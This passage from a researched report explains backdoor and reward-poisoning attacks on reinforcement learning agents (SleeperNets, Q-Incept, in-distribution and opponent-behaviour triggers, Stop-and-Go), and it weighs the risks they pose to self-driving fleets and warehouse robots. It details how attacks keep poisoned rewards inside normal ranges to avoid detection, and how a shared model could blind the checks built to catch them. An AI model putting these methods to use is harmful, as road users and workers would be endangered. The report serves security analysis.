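| Trade BTC | Short Bitcoin | 0.005% | 100% (0) | 97.5% (0.5) | 38.8% (41.8) | 100% (18.5) |
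| Car Racing | Turn right | 0.5% | 100% (0) | 73.0% (46.7) | 44.1% (47.0) | 97.0% (6.3) |
| Breakout | Move right | 0.03% | 100% (0) | 99.8% (0.1) | 99.3% (0.6) | 100% (24.1) |
| Q*bert | Move right | 0.03% | 100% (0) | 98.4% (0.5) | 47.2% (22.2) | 100% (12.9) |

SleeperNets succeeded in every run behind these figures. The evidence that the attack is stealthy is weaker. On Safety Car, the average loss of return was 3.5 per cent, but the spread across seeds was 25 points, and three runs are too few to distinguish that loss from none or from a much larger one. The Highway Merge result is more reliable, with a spread of 0.4 points.

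BadRL's 0.2 per cent on Highway Merge does not show what the attack can do at full strength, because it was run without its tuned trigger. Rathbun and colleagues left out the tuning because it requires access to the victim's network and could improve any of the three attacks, which is reasonable when comparing reward schemes. BadRL also poisons only the states where the target action does most harm, and these are so rare in Highway Merge that it poisoned very little.

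The table also gives each attack's best result from several settings. On Trade BTC, another setting of SleeperNets averaged 66.7 per cent with a spread of 57.7 points, which is what three runs produce if two fully succeed and one fully fails. An attacker with one chance at a company's training run could not pick the best setting afterwards, as researchers can, and would have to find it in advance, probably by practising on a similar task.

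Separate tests of each setting give some idea of how much the theory contributes. Subtracting γV(s′) was decisive in Car Racing, where SleeperNets, with the larger of two bonuses, succeeded 22 per cent of the time with no subtraction, 74 per cent with half and 100 per cent with all of it. In Highway Merge, SleeperNets reached 100 per cent with c at 40 and no subtraction, so its lead over TrojDRL there must come from the rest of the method, namely editing finished episodes and correcting the preceding step.

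The share of training steps poisoned also matters. In Highway Merge, SleeperNets succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time with 0.25 per cent of steps poisoned, but only 1.1 per cent of the time with 0.1 per cent poisoned. When the share rose to 5 per cent, the agents' normal return fell to 77.4 per cent. In easier tasks the attacker could poison far fewer steps than the limit allowed, because the attack paused whenever its success rate was 100 per cent. The share poisoned fell to 0.001 per cent in Breakout and 0.0006 per cent (six steps in a million) in Trade BTC.

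Trade BTC was probably easy to attack because the target action costs the agent little. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that an agent tricked into shorting Bitcoin can reverse the position the next day, so it risks only one day's price change. The trigger was an artificial yes-or-no field added to the data, which the attacker sets to 1. The researchers chose this because changing a real price might make shorting the right decision. In a real market, an attacker would need another way to deliver the trigger unless they controlled a field in the firm's data feed.

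### Keeping rewards within normal limits

The main weakness of SleeperNets is that its rewards can be so large that a developer who plotted them would notice at once. The successful attacks on Highway Merge used a c of 30 or 40, while an agent's return for a whole episode of that task is only about 15.

In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) criticized their own earlier attack, SleeperNets, for producing rewards outside the task's normal range. In Q*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A rule that flags any reward outside the task's range would catch both attacks without false alarms. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which can disable the attack even if nobody is looking for one. If the program clips the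 −9 in the worked example to −1, ignoring the trigger is worth 8 again.

The new attack, Q-Incept, stays inside the range by falsifying the agent's record of what it did. The attacker searches finished episodes for steps where the agent chose well. At some of these steps, the attacker adds the trigger, replaces the recorded action with the target action and sets the reward to the highest seen so far. At some steps where the agent chose badly, the attacker adds the trigger, leaves the action alone and sets the reward to the lowest seen so far.

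In the worked example, suppose the car took the sensible action and reached the state worth 10. In the altered record, it takes the target action instead, earns +1 and reaches the same state, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The alternative is worth 8, so the target action has the higher value, with no reward outside the range of −1 to +1. The car never actually took the target action, so it never experienced the crash that action would have caused.

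The attacker trains a second network on the victim's experience, while the victim is learning, to tell good choices from bad ones. Rathbun and colleagues prove matching theorems on success and stealth under assumptions similar to those for SleeperNets, but with rewards inside the normal range. They ran all three attacks on seven tasks with five seeds each, limiting each attack to rewards within the range already observed. CAGE-2, the one unfamiliar kind of task, simulates defending a computer network, and its target action is to do nothing.

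| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The driving task was again the hardest. Even with 10 per cent of steps poisoned, twenty times the earlier limit, Q-Incept succeeded only 61.6 per cent of the time, with a spread of 23 points. Rathbun and colleagues offer three reasons. The Highway Merge simulator rescales rewards so that the agent receives only positive ones, which prevents the attacker from imposing a penalty. Agents learn the task quickly, which leaves little time to poison them. And a crash ends the episode, so the agent loses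 a lot of reward by taking the target action.

A simple limit on rewards made the attack on driving much harder, which is encouraging for developers. But when Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a second network that had already learned the task, success on Highway Merge rose to 93.4 per cent. Someone who could practise on the same simulator beforehand would have that advantage. Training with the second network ran about 30 per cent slower than under SleeperNets, which an attentive engineer might notice.

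These attacks also work on algorithms other than PPO. Q-Incept had a 92.6 per cent success rate on Q*bert against DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action and reuses stored experience. *TooBadRL* (2025), which optimises the trigger's timing, position and strength, covers three algorithms and nine tasks. Its success rates with PPO include 98 per cent on both a simulated hopping robot and a two-legged walker.

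### Triggers that look ordinary

In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) proposed triggers that the unmodified environment could produce, which they call "in-distribution". For the merging car, such a trigger might be a particular arrangement of vehicles rather than an odd-looking checkerboard in the corner of the camera image. They expect these triggers to be harder to detect, because detection methods usually look for anomalies.

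The main example is a small grid world in which the agent must cross a river of lava through a gap to reach a green square. The grid also has three extra squares of lava, which act as the trigger when they form a cross or a T with the river. During training, whenever the agent saw this pattern, it received a reward only for stepping into the pattern's lava. After training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and walked into the pattern's lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

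Ashcraft and Karra also worked on a game in which four agents must surround a fleeing one. They retrained one pursuer to stop one step short of completing the capture. They report that it often did so but give no success rate. This kind of sabotage could be particularly hard to recognise, because a pursuer that keeps narrowly failing looks unlucky or slightly incompetent.

An ordinary-looking trigger can appear by accident, so a developer might discover the backdoor in testing, or the agent might misbehave when the attacker doesn't want it to. Accidental triggers also violate the *SleeperNets* assumption that triggered states never occur in the ordinary task, though Rathbun and colleagues think an attack can still work if such states are rare enough. The attacker therefore wants a situation that is unusual but easy to create on demand.

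Another agent's behaviour could meet both conditions. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, described in the last section, the trigger was a sequence of moves by a training partner. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) had already used an opponent's behaviour as a trigger in *BACKDOORL*, in two-player contests between simulated bodies. The opponent set off the backdoor by standing still briefly, which is legal and not very suspicious. Wang and colleagues also mention an earlier attack on a learned traffic-control system, in which a car set off the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down.

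Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker supplies the finished policy and so controls all of its training. They first trained an agent to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing the usual reward and adding a penalty for every step. They then wrote a program that played to win until it saw the trigger and played to lose afterwards, and recorded its games. They trained a neural network with a memory to imitate these recordings. The network needs the memory because the trigger, the opponent standing still, is brief, and the victim has to keep losing after it ends.

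| Contest | Victim's wins without trigger | Victim's wins with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged bodies | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal, human-like bodies | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% |

The attack clearly worked, but its results were more mixed than those of an attack that changes pixels. In Run to Goal with human-like bodies, most of the games the victim stopped winning became ties, and it lost less often with the trigger (20.8 per cent of games) than without it (52.2 per cent). In Sumo, the backdoored agent won fewer ordinary games than a clean agent, which won 35.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not report how a clean agent fares against an opponent that stands still, the comparison Kiourti and colleagues asked for. Standing still presumably hurts the player who does it, so this comparison would probably make the backdoor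 look stronger.

Standing still for longer made the attack more damaging but harder to conceal. In Run to Goal with four-legged bodies, the victim won 40.9 per cent of games when the opponent stood still for five steps and 5 per cent when it stood still for a hundred. A later paper, *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), lists triggers made of a sequence of observations, which a defender could miss by inspecting one moment at a time.

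### What the small tests leave out

The 100 per cent success rate on Highway Merge is the probability that the agent chooses to merge right when the trigger is present. Whether a collision follows depends on the traffic, and Rathbun and colleagues do not report how often the triggered car crashed. Kiourti and colleagues did measure the consequences in Breakout, where the trigger had to stay on screen for 20 states or more, on average, before the agent lost a life. A single wrong action may therefore be harmless, and a real attacker may have to keep a trigger in view for some time.

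The driving task is also tiny. The car chooses among a few options once a second, and the agents in the Q-Incept experiments trained for 100,000 steps, or about 28 hours of driving. In all the *SleeperNets* and Q-Incept tests, the agent chose from a fixed list of actions, even in tasks such as Safety Car that originally had continuous controls. Daze and *TooBadRL* have since covered continuous control, but on simulated robots much simpler than a car in traffic.

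Most of the triggers were digital. The experimenters wrote the same pixels directly into the same place in the agent's observation every time. Outside a simulator, distance, lighting and viewing angle would change a trigger's appearance. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an attacker can alter only some of what a real robot observes. A printed picture may change the camera image while the robot's other readings stay normal. The paper also reports tests of printed triggers on a small wheeled robot.

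The *SleeperNets* and Q-Incept experiments test each agent after a single training run. A company might then train the policy further on clean data, combine it with other software or replace it with a new version every few months. BadRL's trigger tuning aims to help a backdoor survive clean updates within one run, but changing the network, simulator or reward function is a much bigger disturbance. An attacker who lost access after the first run could not repair the backdoor and might not be able to check whether it still worked.

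## Self-driving cars

In a 2020 survey, Kiran and colleagues described reinforcement learning for real-world driving as an emerging area. At least three companies with software on public roads now say they use it: Waymo, Tesla and Momenta. A backdoor in one of their systems could therefore endanger people in and around the car. The companies describe their training in blog posts, release notes and a product launch, which give far less detail than a research paper, so any account of how an attack would fare against their systems is mostly inference.

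### Three fielded systems and a toolkit

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes an "inner learning loop" in which the company trains its driving software, the Waymo Driver, in a simulator by rewarding or penalising its actions.

Version 14.3 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) began reaching customers in April 2026. The first item in its release notes, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, is an upgrade to the "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage of training". Tesla also says it improved the handling of small animals by training on harder examples and adding rewards for "proactive safety", and improved the handling of complicated traffic lights by training on hard examples from its customers' cars.

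Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, instead describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". The two accounts are compatible if Tesla trains by imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards, but neither shows how much of the car's behaviour comes from each. Tesla's product is a Level 2 system on the industry's automation scale, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4 and need no human supervision within their service areas.

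Tesla takes training examples from customers' cars, which gives outsiders a small opportunity to influence its training data. Someone could stage odd scenes in front of passing Teslas and hope they are used for training. But Tesla chooses the examples and sets the rewards, and in tests by Zhao and colleagues, poisoning randomly chosen records did little damage.

Momenta, a Chinese company that supplies driving software to car makers, announced in April that its R7 model had entered mass production (Momenta, 2026). The company first trains a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, on recordings of real driving. It then trains the driving system by reinforcement learning inside the world model, which serves as a closed-loop simulator, over "tens of millions of extrapolations". Momenta also reported that more than 800,000 vehicles had its software, up from nearly 300,000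 a year earlier. That figure covers all Momenta systems, and presumably only a small share of the vehicles had R7, which had just entered production.

In the Daze attack, the simulator's developer changed its code. If the simulator is a learned world model, someone might get a similar result by altering the driving recordings it is trained on, so that it predicts a harmless outcome in situations that would really end in a crash. This is conjecture, and the attacker would have to outweigh a great deal of unaltered data.

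The chipmaker Nvidia offers companies that build driving systems, which are among its customers, much of the training process ready-made. Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced Alpamayo 2 Super, a 32-billion-parameter model that Nvidia refined by reinforcement learning. Developers can use it as a teacher for a smaller model that fits in a car. Nvidia also announced AlpaGym, an open-source framework for closed-loop reinforcement learning, with default reward functions and a learned model of the surrounding traffic.

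Nvidia counts more than 400,000 downloads of its Alpamayo reasoning models, though a download may never lead to a car on the road. The main security concern is the number of entry points one supplier can cover, since a developer who used the whole kit would get the starting model, the simulator, the rewards and the simulated drivers from the same place. Open code lets outsiders look for tampering, but it also makes lookalike copies easier to produce.

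### How Waymo trains its Driver

Waymo's account is the fullest of the three. It divides into five steps:

1. Waymo trains a large foundation model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features of the scene. A second part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third part, the World Decoder, takes the output of both and predicts what other road users will do, draws maps and proposes paths for the car.
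2. Waymo adapts the foundation model to three jobs, which gives it three large "teacher" models. The Driver drives, the Simulator generates traffic and sensor data, and the Critic judges the driving.
3. The Driver trains by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, and the Critic evaluates what it does.
4. The teachers are too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils them. Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce a larger one's output.
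5. In the car, the student proposes a path and a separate validation layer checks it before the car follows it.

Waymo does not specify whether reinforcement learning adjusts the teacher, the student or both.

An outer loop also starts from real journeys. The Critic searches the taxis' records for poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the Simulator and Critic test the new version. Waymo releases it only after a safety review. Each release is another opportunity for an attacker to plant a backdoor and for Waymo to catch one.

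The Simulator also uses outside technology. Waymo built its latest simulation model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, because Genie was trained on a huge range of videos and can generate events that the taxis have never encountered, such as tornadoes and stray elephants. Waymo therefore depends on a model whose training data it did not collect, although the model comes from a sister company rather than an anonymous download site.

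### From teacher to student

Engineers at the car maker Xiaomi have described a teacher-and-student system in much more detail in *DriveZero* (2026). The teacher is a small network with 5.7 million parameters, which they trained from scratch with PPO. Five times a second, it receives the positions of nearby road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images, and it controls how quickly the car's acceleration and steering angle change.

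The team built the training worlds from 922,703 recorded scenes and ran up to 196,608 of these worlds at once on 96 graphics processors. Training took about 21 hours. If every world ran for its full 22 seconds before each of the 2,400 updates, the teacher drove for roughly 330 years. Its reward for each step was:

r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

Here h is a penalty for a serious safety event, and d is 1 if such an event has just ended the episode and 0 otherwise. The agent earns the bonus g once, when the car reaches its goal. The six q terms score safety, rule-following and comfort between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies them, so a smooth ride can't make up for tailgating. Five perfect scores and one of 0.1 earn a tenth of the full amount. Flawless driving through all 110 steps of an episode earns a total of 1 from the q terms.

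The reward on an ordinary step therefore never exceeds about 0.009. If an attacker added a bonus as large as those in *SleeperNets*, it would be easy to spot unless it looked like the reward a car gets for reaching its goal.

For each recorded scene, the trained teacher continues the drive from that moment, and the student learns to propose the same path from the camera images. The student itself never drives in the simulator. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives, the student scored 94.8, matching the human drivers in the recordings. Adding simulated scenes to its training raised the score to 95.3.

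In the Xiaomi team's main experiments, simple rules or recordings controlled the other traffic. For real-world deployment, the team uses self-play, in which copies of the policy also drive some of the other vehicles. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) took this method furthest. Its simulator, Gigaflow, generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on one eight-processor machine, and its agents trained for 1.6 billion kilometres without any human driving data. They beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for using only synthetic maps and giving all its vehicles the same dynamics.

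Self-play gives a car practice in recovering from mistakes, which recordings of careful human drivers seldom show. In one example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car starts close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back to its lane, while the version trained by imitation drifts off the road. Self-play also closes off the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse*, in which the attacker supplied a training partner, because the agent trains against its own copies. Developers who use somebody else's traffic model still depend on an outside training partner.

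Distillation of the kind in *DriveZero* might remove a backdoor by accident. The student copies only what the teacher does in the recorded scenes. If an attacker plants a backdoor in the teacher that is triggered by a very rare arrangement of vehicles, and no recorded scene contains that arrangement, the student has no example of the target action to copy. A more common arrangement would be more likely to pass the backdoor on to the student, but also more likely to reveal it in testing. This teacher takes no images as input, so the trigger for its backdoor couldn't be a patch of pixels. An attacker who wanted to use a roadside sign would have to tamper with the student's training.

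The same reasoning would apply to Waymo if it uses reinforcement learning only on the teacher model. If Waymo also trains the student with reinforcement learning, a backdoor introduced at that stage would directly enter the model that drives the car.

### Checks that share a foundation

Waymo says that its Driver, Simulator and Critic are "all fueled by the same underlying AI", and presents this as a strength. An improvement to the foundation model improves all three, but a fault in it could also affect them all, including the Simulator and Critic, which exist to train and test the Driver.

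If the foundation model fails to register motorcycles of a certain shape, because of poor data or because somebody planted the flaw, the Driver plans a path through such a motorcycle. The Critic, reviewing the same journey, may also register the lane as empty and find no fault. The Simulator may seldom generate these motorcycles, so the Driver gets little practice with them. The reward matters most, because a Critic that misses the danger will keep rewarding the Driver for ignoring it. This would have an effect similar to reward poisoning, even though nobody had tampered with the rewards.

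The validation layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this layer "independent" and a "hard backstop", but it also describes the layer as AI-based and drawing on "techniques like Reinforcement Learning". Waymo's earlier account says that the World Decoder, the part of the foundation model that proposes the paths, also produces "signals for trajectory validation". So even if the layer is separate software, it may get some of its information from the model it checks.

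If a backdoor affects only the Driver's choice of path, the validation layer still has a correct list of nearby objects, and a rule against hitting them should block any path that would cause a collision. But if the fault removes an object from the list, the rule cannot block a path that hits that object. An attacker who wanted to get past the checks would therefore gain more by compromising the foundation model than by compromising the reinforcement learning stage.

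Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Driver proposes a dangerous path once in a million miles and the validation layer misses one dangerous path in a thousand. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in a billion miles. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths come from a shared fault that also makes the validation layer miss them, one gets through about every ten million miles, a hundred times as often.

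Waymo has several defences against this worry. Lidar and radar measure distance directly, so a simple rule based on those measurements needs little from a learned model. The company trains the three teachers for different jobs, which may remove some shared faults. Its records also include real crashes, however the Critic rates them. Waymo is aware of the general problem and warns that a Driver without a strong Critic risks "grading its own homework". It hasn't published how much of the validation layer's input comes from the shared model, information that would largely settle the question.

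Waymo mainly disagrees with companies that have no separate checking layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems", which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios lists Tesla among the companies developing such systems, and points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. The security argument for a separate check holds regardless of Waymo's motive. Tesla's most independent check is the person in the driver's seat, who is separate from the car's software. But people get bored when they supervise a machine, and a sudden swerve may leave them almost no time to react.

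### Poisoning experiments on driving

Most research on attacking learned driving systems uses much simpler simulators than those described above. In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) review 86 studies of attacks and defences and ask which apply to cars. They warn that end-to-end systems do not clearly separate perception, planning and control, so a single attack can affect all three.

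The trigger in the *SleeperNets* merge test and the Daze intersection test was an added signal or a prepared object. Another study used only the movement of other cars as the trigger.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, attacked a controller designed to prevent traffic jams. When people drive round a circular track at what should be a constant speed, small differences grow into waves of braking that travel backwards through the traffic. Earlier research had shown that one automated car can smooth out these waves. The controller observes vehicles' positions and speeds and sets the automated car's acceleration, and on the two-lane track it also changes lanes. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator.

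To plant the backdoor, they recorded what the clean controller did in many ordinary situations, added trigger situations that were each paired with a harmful acceleration, and retrained the network on the mixture. The method needs no access to the rewards, but the attacker must be able to retrain the model before handing it to the victim.

Each trigger is a combination of speeds and distances that could occur in real traffic. The researchers ruled out impossible ones, such as a gap shorter than a car, and preferred values close to ordinary data. An attacker sets off the backdoor by driving in front of the victim's car and adjusting speed.

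Wang and colleagues designed two attacks. In the congestion attack, the automated car brakes or accelerates sharply when the driver behind is too close to respond smoothly. The resulting traffic wave moves away from the attacker, which makes the cause hard to trace. In the insurance attack, the attacker's car brakes hard and the automated car speeds up as if the road ahead were clear. The attacker then claims compensation for the crash.

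Once the automated car begins to accelerate, this second trigger stays active until the cars collide, because the shrinking gap between them is part of the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to hold it in place, as in Breakout.

The backdoored controllers lost at most 1 per cent of their ordinary reward, and the triggers caused the intended crashes and jams. The researchers also argue mathematically that the number of trigger examples an attacker needs doesn't grow with the complexity of the road network, even though training the clean controller takes more data on more complex roads. If that holds outside the simulator, larger systems would be no safer from this attack.

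The experiment was much simpler than running a self-driving taxi service on city streets. The cars drove around one-lane and two-lane circuits among simulated drivers, and the controller received exact speeds and positions, which a real car has to estimate. No separate safety system checked the controller's decisions. An ordinary automatic emergency brake responds when a car ahead is getting rapidly closer, as in the insurance attack, and would probably prevent the crash or make it less severe. The insurance attack also requires the attacker to be in the car that gets hit. Emergency braking would do less against the congestion attack, because hard braking looks like caution.

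### The safety record

Driverless taxis have so far been much safer than human drivers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it publishes crash rates per million miles beside a benchmark for people driving in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
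| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The top row amounts to about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo calculated these figures itself from crash reports that US law requires. The calculations involve some judgement, because Waymo raises the injury figure for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes and weights it towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

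An outside study found a smaller but still large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reviewed reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a typical driver would have reported to the police. According to its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive puts Waymo's rate at 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, close to the company's own figure.

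Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars were 91 per cent less likely to run into the back of another vehicle. IIHS could not do the same calculation for other driverless-car companies, because they don't publish their mileage.

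Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. Tesla says customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025, and that major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on road type. The company acknowledges that it did not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, all of which affect when people switch the system on. The figures also measure the software and a supervising driver together, so they can't show how the network would perform alone.

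These numbers don't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning. They do limit how often a random fault could cause a serious crash, but not how often a backdoor could. A random fault that had caused no serious crash in 271 million miles would very likely have a true rate below one in 90 million miles.

### One trigger and many identical cars

A worked example can compare the two dangers. It borrows Waymo's figures for scale, but nothing suggests that Waymo's software has a backdoor. Take a fleet of taxis that all run the same policy and together drive 4 million miles a week, a rate that Waymo says it has passed. The other numbers are assumptions:

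- A runtime check blocks 90 per cent of dangerous swerves.
- One in ten of the swerves that get through injures somebody.
- In the first case, a random fault makes the policy choose a dangerous swerve once every 100,000 miles.
- In the second case there is no random fault, but an attacker puts a trigger beside a busy junction. In one evening 200 of the taxis pass it, and 60 per cent of them respond.

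Random fault: 4,000,000 × (1/100,000) × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.4 injury crashes a week

Trigger: 200 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.2 injury crashes in one evening

The random fault adds 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, which would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77, still 80 per cent below the human benchmark. The attacker causes as many injury crashes in one evening as the random fault causes in three weeks.

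The second result depends most on the check. If the check shares the policy's flaw and blocks nothing, the attacker causes 12 injury crashes instead of 1.2. At Waymo's published rates, a fleet of this size has about 2.7 injury crashes a week, and human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. One such evening would cancel roughly a week of the fleet's safety benefit, so the attacker would have to repeat it every week to cancel a year's benefit.

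The company would probably not let that happen, because several crashes at one junction in one evening are easy to notice, and a company that can suspend its service remotely might do so after the second or third. The random fault could go unnoticed for longer, because it might take more than a year to distinguish 0.4 extra crashes a week from chance. An attacker could avoid a quick suspension by setting up triggers at many junctions at once, but that would take more people and equipment and leave more evidence.

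The backdoor would remain in every car while the service was suspended. The company would have to find the trigger, or replace the policy with one it had reason to trust, before the taxis could safely return. Meanwhile, their passengers would still need to travel. If human drivers covered the same distance and crashed at the benchmark rate, each week without the taxis would mean about 12 more injury crashes, as many as the attack caused with the check disabled.

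## Warehouse robots

Unlike a taxi company, a warehouse company can protect people from a faulty robot by keeping them away from it. Where people and robots share a floor, the danger depends on whether a learned policy directs a whole fleet, moves a robot's body or handles objects. Companies have deployed reinforcement learning to move robots' bodies. The published evidence on directing fleets comes from simulations and past data, while the evidence on handling objects comes mainly from experiments on real robots.

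### Directing a fleet

The system that Krnjaic and colleagues tested in simulation divides the job of filling orders into three layers:

1. A manager agent observes the orders and everyone's position, and assigns each worker a zone, such as an aisle. The workers are human pickers and the vehicles that carry the goods.
2. Each worker's policy chooses an item location within that zone.
3. A conventional route-finding program works out the shortest path to the location.

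The zones make the task much easier to learn. In the largest layout, dividing the warehouse into 24 zones reduces a worker's choice from 1,392 locations to about 58. A picker gets a reward of 0.1 for each item it places on a vehicle. A vehicle gets 0.1 for each item it receives and another 0.1 for delivering the order. Both lose 0.01 per time step, which discourages delay. The manager's reward is the sum of its workers' rewards, and all the policies train together.

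In each of four layouts in Dematic's simulator, one version of this system completed 11 to 19 per cent more picks per hour than the better of Dematic's two rules, and up to 41 per cent more than the worse one. The simulated pickers always go where the policy sends them, but real people may not. The reward also ignores how far pickers walk. Krnjaic and colleagues link walking distance to employees' welfare and leave it for future work. An attacker who controlled the manager could send people on long, pointless walks or crowd them into aisles full of vehicles.

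A learned policy can also determine which robots have right of way. In March 2026, the MIT News article *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* described such a system from researchers at MIT and the automation company Symbotic, which paid for the work. A neural network ranks the robots by priority, and a conventional planner then directs their movements. In simulated warehouses that differed from those used in training, each robot delivered about 25 per cent more packages than under traditional methods.

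MIT News calls the system "still far away from real-world deployment". It also reports that a jam or collision can force a company to shut a whole warehouse for hours. If the system were in use, an attacker could plant a backdoor that gives the wrong robots priority on the busiest day of the year, causing expensive damage without hurting anyone.

Amazon is the most important company for judging the claim that warehouses use reinforcement learning on a large scale, because it describes itself as the world's largest operator of mobile robots. Its researchers have published work on reinforcement learning for warehouses, but they did not test it in a working warehouse.

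In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control*, Li, Benosman and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to slow down the machines that label packages when the conveyors after them are filling up. The policy chooses new settings every 15 minutes. They trained it on 65,088 records from a large warehouse and tested it on 21,510 later ones. They estimate that the best policy raised the long-run reward by 22.97 per cent and cut the time spent slowing the machines by 3.18 per cent.

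The second figure depends heavily on one of the five training runs, in which that time fell by 9.14 per cent, compared with between 1.5 and 1.8 per cent in the other four. The estimated immediate reward also fell by 114 per cent on average, which Li and colleagues attribute to the policy's focus on the long term. Another algorithm they tried performed 9.9 per cent better in the long run than the warehouse's existing control by one of their two estimates, but worse by the other, which came from a learned model of the conveyors. Only a trial on a real conveyor could show which estimate is right.

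*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for Amazon that chooses which half-empty storage boxes, called totes, to combine and whether a person or a robot should move the items. The researchers tested it only in simulation.

In July 2025, Amazon announced its millionth robot and said that DeepFleet, its best-known fleet system, "will coordinate" robot movements across its network, cutting travel time by 10 per cent. *DeepFleet* (2025), a technical paper published by Amazon Robotics the following month, describes four models that learn to predict how robots will move. The largest training set covered about 5 million robot-hours. The models learn by matching recorded movements, without any reward, and the paper mentions reinforcement learning only as one of several ways to adapt them later.

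The researchers also write that they "eventually hope to use" what the models learn "for applications beyond simulation", which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's announcement of a system for its whole network. Amazon may have added reinforcement learning to the deployed version without publishing it, but the public evidence on DeepFleet does not show that reinforcement learning directs a real warehouse fleet.

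### Moving a robot's body

The clearest deployed example is Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories, helps dismantle nuclear plants and patrols mines. Although these are not warehouse jobs, the same kind of controller could move a robot around a warehouse. According to its maker, Boston Dynamics, Spot's older controller planned dozens of possible step sequences in less than a millisecond, scored them and used the best. Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls. However, the planning used a lot of computing power, and changing the scoring to prevent one kind of fall risked causing another.

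Boston Dynamics now uses a learned policy for the part of the walking strategy that engineers found hard to program, and a conventional controller for the part it already did well. The company trained the policy in more than a million simulations with varying stairs, rough ground and friction, and rewarded it for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things.

Before release, engineers tested the policy in hundreds of simulated scenarios and then on the company's own test robots, which together run for more than 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell, the engineers recreated the fall in simulation where they could and used it for training or testing. Customers received the policy in an ordinary software update.

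This is a good way to find accidental falls, but a backdoor would probably survive it unless the test robots met the trigger. The update would then deliver the backdoor to every customer. The conventional controller offers some protection, because it limits what the learned policy can make the robot do. Boston Dynamics regards that limit as a drawback and is testing designs without it to gain agility, including one that lets Spot climb boxes more than 70 centimetres high. Removing the limit also increases what a compromised policy could make the robot do.

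Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, lifts totes from mobile robots and places them on conveyors at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. According to Nvidia's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, Agility trains Digit's whole-body controller by reinforcement learning in Nvidia's simulator, over millions of episodes. Agility then runs the same policy in a second simulator, where contact between objects works slightly differently. This can reveal whether the policy relies on a quirk of the first simulator.

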